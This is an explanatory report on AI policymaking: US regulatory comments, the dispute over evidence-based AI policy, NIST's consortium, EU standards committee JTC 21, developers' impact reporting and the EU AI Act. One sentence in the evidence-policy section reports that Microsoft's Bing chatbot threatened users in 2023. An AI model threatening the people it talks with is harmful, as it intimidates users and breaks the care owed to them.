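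The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished several roles for experts in policy disputes. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an honest broker uses it to widen the range of options and leaves the choice to policymakers. Tran and colleagues call businesses issue advocates because they cite little and rely on their own standing and experience. They call civil society organisations honest brokers because these organisations cite many sources of every kind. Universities and government bodies are closer to Pielke's "science arbiter", an expert who answers factual questions.

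Citation counts are a poor guide to whether a group is acting as an honest broker or an issue advocate. A rights group could ask an agency to ban facial recognition and cite ten court rulings, ten news investigations and ten computer science papers. The volume and variety of its sources would make it look like an honest broker, but all thirty could support a single option. Tran and colleagues write that civil society groups seem to draw on "whatever sources support their position", which is a fair description of an issue advocate. They also acknowledge that they did not record which options each comment endorsed. Such advocacy isn't dishonest, and an agency may learn a great deal from it, but calling these groups honest brokers assumes an impartiality that nobody has measured.

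### Whether comments change rules

Many of the AI dockets have not produced a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether better evidence had any effect. Most of what researchers know about how comments influence rules comes from other subjects, especially the environment.

Agencies often cite comments without acting on them. Alexander Love (2026), whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies frequently cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to build a record that will hold up in court. A researcher whose comment is cited in a final rule has therefore gained access but may not have influenced the rule.

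The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when they asked for a different policy.

Early research on public comments found little sign that businesses had an advantage. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, using more data, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. In a survey, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which ought to favour universities. But Levin notes that officials also tend to listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond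 Notice-and-Comment*, describe organised interests sending enormous comments that seem designed for use in later litigation, while individuals mostly send mass letters with little new information. If agencies answer comments mainly to protect themselves in court, they may give less weight to a research institute's evidence than to that of a company that can afford to sue.

Mobilising large numbers of people does not seem to make up for this. The study *Policy Influence* found little evidence that public pressure campaigns make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but legislators disproportionately sided with coalitions led by businesses and other private interests.

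In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, because a rule can contain hundreds of them. They used language models to extract 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings and to match comments to them. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Part of this gap probably arose because rules that attract many comments also change more in general. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87 is compatible with no effect or a large one.

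Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations, and most revisions were to text that nobody had discussed. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that someone opposed and 68.3% of those that someone supported, so opposition didn't seem to make revision more likely. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, second thoughts inside the agency, deadlines and lawsuits explain most changes. A difference between a draft AI rule and the final version therefore doesn't by itself show that a commenter had influence, because more than half of the text that drew little or no comment changed anyway.

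### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Almost everyone in these debates asks for policy based on evidence. In a 2021 memorandum, Biden told agencies to be guided by the best available science and data. Trump withdrew the memorandum in January 2025 and four months later ordered agencies to follow "gold standard science". The main disagreement is over what governments should do about AI while the evidence is incomplete.

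*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 proposal by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. It sets four milestones for researchers and governments: classifying the ways AI could cause harm, studying how much AI adds to existing risk, classifying the possible policies, and drawing up a plan that matches policies to different circumstances. Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on the AI Bill of Rights, were among the co-authors, as was Arvind Narayanan, so this was not simply an industry position. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

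Others have used similar arguments to oppose particular laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models partly because he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check an estimate against. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until researchers know how AI's risks differ from those of ordinary software. The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would be expensive and hard to reverse, since a government that guesses wrong may block useful products without reducing the real danger.

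Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to answer them. They mainly object that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases remain in the words and ideas the model associates with that group. A good record can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, the space shuttle's earlier successful launches led engineers to neglect warnings.

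Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They point out that five of the proposal's seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and several founders of AI companies, had business affiliations that it did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 says that some authors have unlisted affiliations, but does not name those affiliations. The proposal should have disclosed them, but they do not refute its argument. People who want to delay a rule can use the same words as people who sincerely doubt that it would work.

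More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had adopted nine in full and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

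The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but do not specify what regulators should do about these measures. Casper and colleagues call the four milestones "unworkably vague" for similar reasons, and note that a public database of AI risks arguably met the first before the proposal appeared. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now.

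A high standard of proof can be a problem for AI ethics researchers, whichever harms they care about. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford technology centre, has dismissed rules on AI discrimination, saying there has not been "massive evidence" of a problem. Researchers had published studies such as Gender Shades years earlier, but those studies were possible because the researchers could test the products from outside. A rejected job applicant usually cannot test the employer's software, and a researcher may not know which employers use it.

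Tran and colleagues add that businesses cited little evidence in their comments, which conflicts with the AI industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. The criticism is plausible, but they did not check whether the companies making those calls were the ones citing few sources.

Under process rules, companies and agencies can fill in the forms without learning anything. The Justice Department, for example, entered "None" for key risks under OMB's 2024 memo. Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem and propose publishing redacted versions of developers' documents, giving regulators the full versions, and letting courts compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors.

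## Standards bodies in the United States and Europe

Laws and agency rules on AI often leave their most important terms undefined. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Before a company can test its product against that requirement, someone has to decide which groups of people to compare, how to measure the gap between them and how big a gap is too big. Governments often leave those decisions to standards bodies, where companies, engineers and other interested parties agree on definitions, procedures and measurements.

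Standards bodies tend to require companies to follow procedures rather than achieve specific outcomes. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.7. It would fail a standard that set a minimum ratio of 0.8, the rule of thumb that US regulators apply to hiring tests. But if a standard instead required the company to measure the gap, record it and follow a set procedure for reducing it, the software could pass with the gap still there. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of Europe's AI standards committee, acknowledged that this approach makes outcomes harder to enforce, in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

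### The case for sociotechnical expertise

In July 2023 Alondra Nelson, who had already left the White House, and the philosopher Seth Lazar published an essay in *Science* called *AI safety on whose terms?* They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, current or future. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) still cites the essay in support of the same position.

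Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that technical tests alone are not enough to govern AI. For example, a hospital might buy software that warns nurses when a patient is developing sepsis. The software might catch most cases in tests on old records, but raise so many false alarms on a busy ward that the nurses learn to ignore it. Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem, but a researcher who spent a week on the ward would probably notice it.

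For this reason, Data & Society (2024) recommended that policymakers combine technical audits with ongoing evaluation of systems in real use, and study how decisions and information move through a workplace. In a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, Data & Society added that open-ended observation can uncover effects nobody thought to test for and gives the people affected a say. Some researchers at technology companies agree that current tests are limited. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft told a National Academies workshop that evaluations tend to cover models instead of complete systems, and that some risks are hard to measure without social science methods.

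Governments quickly adopted the term "sociotechnical". NIST's risk management framework already described AI systems that way, and Britain's AI Safety Institute promised to build "sociotechnical infrastructure". But an agency's use of the term does not mean that it has hired sociologists.

### Inside the US consortium

In late 2023, NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium that would support its new AI Safety Institute, and listed "socio-technical methodologies" among the kinds of expertise it wanted. Members could also contribute models, data or facilities. To join, an organisation sent a letter describing its technical capabilities and signed a research agreement. NIST planned for members to form working groups, collaborate on research and help produce guidance and draft standards.

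The consortium membership list that NIST (2024) published in February 2024 includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, BP and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. It also includes the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury co-founded. Membership gave organisations a form of access, but it was little evidence of influence because the consortium had more than 280 members.

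Data & Society was a member of the consortium, which Oduro, Marwick, Meyer and colleagues (2025) examined in *Troubling translation*. They also studied the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network through which Data & Society brings researchers and officials together. Oduro and colleagues found that researchers had to build relationships with officials and practitioners whose work and incentives differ from their own, and that "translating" findings into simpler language, as academics are often advised to do, was not enough. They recommend using governments' existing channels for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about.

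Most of the study's authors work at Data & Society, so it is partly an account of their own organisation's efforts. Still, their conclusion fits what happened at the White House, where Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and Friedler got their wording into federal rules after taking government jobs. It also suggests why open membership may not help small institutes much. A large company can pay staff to stay in contact with the same officials for years, while an institute with one policy specialist has to start again when that person leaves.

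In September 2024, researchers were still urging the AI Safety Institute to include sociotechnical perspectives. Nelson's laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton invited academics and civil society leaders to meet the AI Safety Institute's leadership and staff that month, and the guests made this case at the meeting, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The meeting gave them much better access than a place on a list of 280, but Trump won the presidential election less than two months later.

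### The end of the "safety" institute

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

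In May 2026, NIST relaunched the consortium as the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from its name. Its new aims include encouraging adoption of AI and promoting American technology. NIST invited "technically capable organizations" to join on a first-come, first-served basis. Its announcement does not mention sociotechnical methods.

Some of the consortium's six task groups still do work that ethics or safety researchers wanted. One is writing templates for documenting datasets and models, similar to the model cards that came out of AI ethics research. Another has resumed work on chemical and biological security. A third has "Bias Effects" in its name, but it works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST does not list discrimination among the group's subjects. Another group prepares "zero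 drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies, so members may still influence how companies test AI.

The government centre is in a weak position. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November it had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre has dropped the terms ethics researchers use, and safety researchers outside government cannot check or build on its unpublished tests.

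### How Europe writes standards for the AI Act

Standards matter more in the EU because they can have legal force. The European Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write a "harmonised" standard, then assesses the result. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few are likely to do the extra work. Makers of most high-risk AI systems also assess their own products, so a standard may be the most detailed test those products undergo.

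The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write standards for AI. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to cover ten subjects, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for compliance with fundamental rights, according to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory.

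An expert usually joins JTC 21 by paying to belong to a national standards body and asking it for a nomination. Each national body's "mirror committee" agrees on the country's position. Working groups draft the text by consensus, and national delegations vote on it. Before the final stage, a draft goes to public enquiry, where people from any member country can comment without belonging to a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee then works through the comments in meetings with strict time limits.

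EU law also guarantees places for four organisations, one each for workers, consumers, environmental interests and small businesses. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. All four receive EU money but have no vote.

Fees are a minor expense for a multinational. For a small organisation, the time required is a greater burden than the fees. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job. Experts typically pay for their own travel, and one nonprofit waited nine months to get access to documents. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. An anonymous expert recalled realising that people from seven countries who had raised their hands to make much the same point "all have the same line manager".

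### Who takes part in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 143 people who said they took part or whom others had identified as participants.

| Sector | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
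| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Commission says JTC 21 has more than 200 experts, so the search missed over a quarter of them. It may also overstate the share of consultants, because those who sell advice on the AI Act have an obvious reason to advertise their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to suspect a bias in who lists their membership online.

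More than half of the company representatives work for European firms. US companies supply nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, which is roughly as many as civil society supplies. This count alone does not establish the claim in the investigation's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". Corporate Europe Observatory has better evidence about who does the work and who controls the votes. An official in one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write standards. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although they must present the position their committee has agreed.

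Civil society makes up an even smaller share of the national committees, with 4% of the members in France and two of 89 in Britain. Company representatives make up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025).

JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He had also published a progress chart for the committee's standards, a step he called highly unusual. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group reviews the newsletter that ETUC publishes to encourage wider participation.

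The European Commission gave the fuller defence in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), calling industry's majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said far more rights experts were taking part than in standards work for other product safety laws, and named ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. The Commission pays for some of this participation and can refuse to cite a finished standard. The European Parliament and national governments can also object.

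Outsiders cannot easily check the Commission's comparison. In January 2025 the Commission said it had access to the full list of members, but when Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations in May, it replied that it had no documents showing them. Both statements could be true if the list gives only each expert's national standards body, in which case the Commission could not reliably count how many experts work for companies either.

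### The dispute over the meaning of "risk"

JTC 21 drew on existing international standards. Most of the 11 documents on AI that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 came from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's newsletter. Civil society has less access at the international level. The four organisations with guaranteed places in Europe have no automatic right to join the international AI committee, whose chair is a vice president of Huawei's research arm.

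The most contested imported standard was ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use of AI. A Microsoft employee who had edited it was also JTC 21's editor for the European equivalent. An expert active in both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it.

The main problem was the definition of "risk". ISO generally defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which may include making a profit. In the AI Act, risk means the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm to people's rights. Under ISO's definition, a company whose hiring software shortlists fewer women could treat the cost of fixing it as a business risk and weigh that against the risk to female applicants. The AI Act requires the company to reduce the risk to applicants to an acceptable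 level.

JTC 21 members agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the AI Act and departing from the rest. The argument over the text delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. Some people involved suspected that companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to settle matters internationally, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence of that motive.

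Rights groups wanted this outcome, but nobody has shown that they caused it. The anonymous expert does not single out civil society as the source of the objection. The Commission also said publicly that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act, and it could refuse to cite the standard, so even a committee made up entirely of company staff would have had a reason to give way.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, thinks critics had already lost the more important argument when industry persuaded legislators to treat a social question as a technical one. He points out that a company can follow every step in a standard on representative data and still cause the harm the standard is meant to prevent.

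### Attempts to open the process

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

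In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, as the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016. Seven officials observe JTC 21 and advise on the law, but they do not vote or write the text. The Commission also plans to assess the finished standards itself. It had previously used the consultancy EY for such reviews, and EY has people on JTC 21.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That is a success for the campaigners, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act.

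The Commission has also proposed cutting the average time it takes to set a European standard from six years to four and widening participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Shorter deadlines could make it harder for an organisation with one person reading every draft to keep up. A group of academics would go further and have the Commission preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They think the present system works well for ordinary questions of product safety and compatibility.

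Individual researchers can already contribute to some of the drafts. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for a draft standard on bias, outlines it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline marks the part on how to measure bias "help welcomed" and gives an email address for suggestions and papers. A researcher who sends a usable measure could have more effect on the final test than one who publishes another critique of the committee.

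### What developers and outside researchers measure

Standards writers need measurements to choose from, and developers and independent researchers supply different ones. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 other sources, mostly independent papers and leaderboards. They scored how much detail each source gave on each of seven subjects: 0 if it did not cover the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

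Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Reuel and colleagues scored each developer's report on all seven subjects but found independent papers by searching for each subject separately, and a paper about bias will describe how it measured bias. The developers' scores are still low, as these averages for four large companies show.

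| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
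| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Developers' reporting on the environment has declined since 2023. Models released in the last three quarters of 2022 averaged between 1.4 and 2.3 on this subject, but those from the first three quarters of 2025 averaged less than 0.3. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias tests for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one. The trend for bias is less steady, though. The average rose to 1.09 in the study's final quarter, the highest since early 2023, although only 11 models came out that quarter.

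Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models, which is too few to represent the industry. One company interviewee said the company played down bias "given the current political climate". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" that companies stayed silent about to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content got more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass the company. As in the interviews Ahlawat and colleagues conducted two years earlier, legal requirements could change these priorities. One developer said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us".

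Independent researchers can make up for some of this neglect by testing public models for stereotypes without the company's help, but they cannot learn from a model how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned that labour, and independent researchers had published almost nothing on it either.

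## The EU AI Act, from rights campaign to simplification

The standards that JTC 21 is writing will support the EU AI Act, which European rights groups spent three years trying to strengthen. The groups won several protections that the European Commission had left out of its first draft, but national governments narrowed most of them in the final negotiations. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems a few days before they were due to apply.

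### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopted their own version and then settled their differences in closed talks known as trilogues. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates.

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI according to how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk uses are legal if the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.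 Most other software has few or no new obligations.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a "provider" under the Act, and an employer that uses it is a "deployer". The Commission's draft put nearly all the duties on providers and gave the applicants no rights of their own. Much of the campaign was about changing that.

### The coalition and its methods

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, led the campaign. In November 2021 it issued a joint statement with 119 other organisations. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists the groups that drafted the statement, including AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, the migrants' rights network PICUM and ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work.

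*Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* (Pingen, 2022) reports that the statement called the Commission's approach to risk dysfunctional. The draft assigned uses to risk categories in advance, although the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This criticism applies the sociotechnical argument to legislation. The coalition wanted more bans, a requirement that deployers assess the effects on people's rights, a public register of where high-risk systems are used, and ways for people to complain. It also opposed special treatment for police, border and security agencies.

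Legislators needed wording as well as joint statements, so coalition members drafted amendments that members of Parliament could table, and briefed them on subjects such as predictive policing and border surveillance. In July 2023, as the trilogues began, 150 organisations signed another statement, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023). The Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre, organised an appeal for mandatory rights assessments, which more than a hundred academics signed that September.

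Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, steered the Act through Parliament and represented Parliament in the negotiations. Benifei supported the rights assessments, and Green and Left members were the campaign's most dependable allies on bans. Some support for bans came before the joint statement, so the coalition can't take sole credit for those Parliament later adopted. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on face recognition in public in June 2021, and that October Parliament passed a resolution against facial recognition by police in public spaces and against predictive policing.

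### What the coalition won and lost

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after rejecting conservative members' attempts to restore exceptions for police facial recognition. The final talks that December lasted 37 hours. Truthout reported that French, German and Italian representatives tried to weaken the bill in the late stages.

| Demand | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Result |
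|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Ban for police, with exceptions | Full ban | Ban for police, with exceptions | Mostly lost in the final talks |
| Ban predictive policing | No ban; high-risk rules | Broad ban | Ban on predictions about a person that rely solely on profiling or personality | Diluted in the final talks |
| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Diluted in the final talks |
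| Rights impact assessments by deployers | None | Nearly all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Won in Parliament, then diluted |
| Public register of systems in use | Providers register | Public authorities also register | Public authorities also register, but police, migration and border entries are secret | Partly won |
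| Right to complain and get an explanation | None | Both, plus a right to take the regulator to court | Both, without the new right to go to court | Partly won |
| Ban risk profiling of migrants | No ban; high-risk rules | No ban; high-risk rules | No ban; high-risk rules | Lost before the final talks |
| No exemption for national security | Military exemption only | Military exemption only | Exemption for military, defence and national security | Lost to national governments |

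The impact assessment is the best evidence of the coalition's influence. The coalition asked for one in 2021 and Parliament later added it, although neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position included it. Companies had little reason to want it. The academics' appeal and Benifei's support also mattered, and the idea resembles the assessments that AI Now had proposed for public agencies in 2018. But the final requirement covers far fewer deployers than the campaigners wanted. For example, a job centre must assess a system that ranks applicants, but an ordinary private employer using the same software need not.

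The register has a similar gap, because private deployers don't have to list the systems they use. A rejected applicant can find out that a hiring product exists but not which employers use it. If the applicant complains, the authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not guarantee the applicant a remedy.

The exceptions let police use live facial recognition to look for victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in serious cases. They can also search recorded footage under looser conditions. Governments had added the national security exemption to the Council's position in 2022, and France was among those that wanted it. The coalition also failed to stop European companies from exporting systems that the EU bans at home.

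Industry's main gain was Article 6(3), which lets a provider decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if, for instance, the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls this article "a huge victory for industry lobbyists".

The campaigners were scathing about the Act. Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, concluded that it put industry, security services and police ahead of the rule of law. Amnesty International, in its *EU* statement of March 2024, told other countries to learn from the EU's failure. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Aszódi, 2024), written for AlgorithmWatch, compared the law with the coalition's demands and found many missed opportunities. The Act does look weak against those demands, but it contains new bans, new duties for public authorities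 and a right to complain, none of which were in the Commission's draft. Most of these additions match something the coalition had asked for.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's draft had no rules for models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots. France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed covering them. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 did so, but left most of the details for the Commission to decide later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council adopted its position, so the chatbot's popularity and the warnings of 2023 cannot explain why governments first took up the subject.

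The events of 2023 made the rules more ambitious. In April, twelve members of Parliament who were working on the Act, including Benifei and Tudorache, published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, disagreed with its more alarmist statements, and promised rules tailored to powerful models. This is good evidence that the letter influenced the agenda, because the negotiators themselves said they were responding to it.

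Ethics researchers were also asking for such rules, but for different reasons. A few days earlier, AI Now, DAIR and other experts had published a brief arguing that the Act should not exempt general-purpose models. They wrote that developers choose the data and design that cause many later harms, and should not be able to shift all responsibility to customers with a legal disclaimer. Parliament's June 2023 position required developers to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, which suited both groups.

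The companies wanted lighter rules. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

In September 2023, von der Leyen gave a speech that echoed the extinction statement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, cite it as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy. Parliament and the Council had both adopted rules for general-purpose models before the speech, so it cannot have put those models on the agenda. But it may have helped the case for treating the most capable models separately, a plan that negotiators developed that autumn.

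In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They worried that binding rules would hold back European developers, especially France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also owned shares in the company. The three governments only partly succeeded. The final Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry this risk.

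### Who shaped the code of practice

Since these duties are broad, the Act calls for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. Bareis and colleagues single out the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

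The other leaders were more varied. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and critic of technology companies' power, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. One of her vice-chairs was Anka Reuel, who later led the study of how developers evaluate their models' social impacts. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 proposal on evidence-based AI policy, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

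Even so, later drafts of the code gave discrimination less weight. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Rights groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, protested. Under the final code of July 2025, companies must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that it doesn't.

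The chairs could defend the narrower list by arguing that discrimination usually depends on how someone uses a model, which the high-risk rules cover. That defence weakened in 2026, when the EU postponed those rules.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Act let the Commission make the code generally valid across the EU, but legislators removed that power in 2026, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect. A company can still use an approved code to show that it complies with the Act.

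### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The Commission appointed two bodies in June 2026 to advise its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A scientific panel provides independent expertise, mainly on those models, and an advisory forum represents interest groups.

The European Commission lists the panel's 60 members. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long studied existential risk, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who works on the governance of advanced AI. By a rough count, more than a dozen members are known for work on catastrophic risks or on testing frontier models, including Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave. The panel also includes Judith Simon, a philosopher who studies the ethics of information technology, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist who has worked on AI ethics for years. Four members had led working groups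 on the code of practice.

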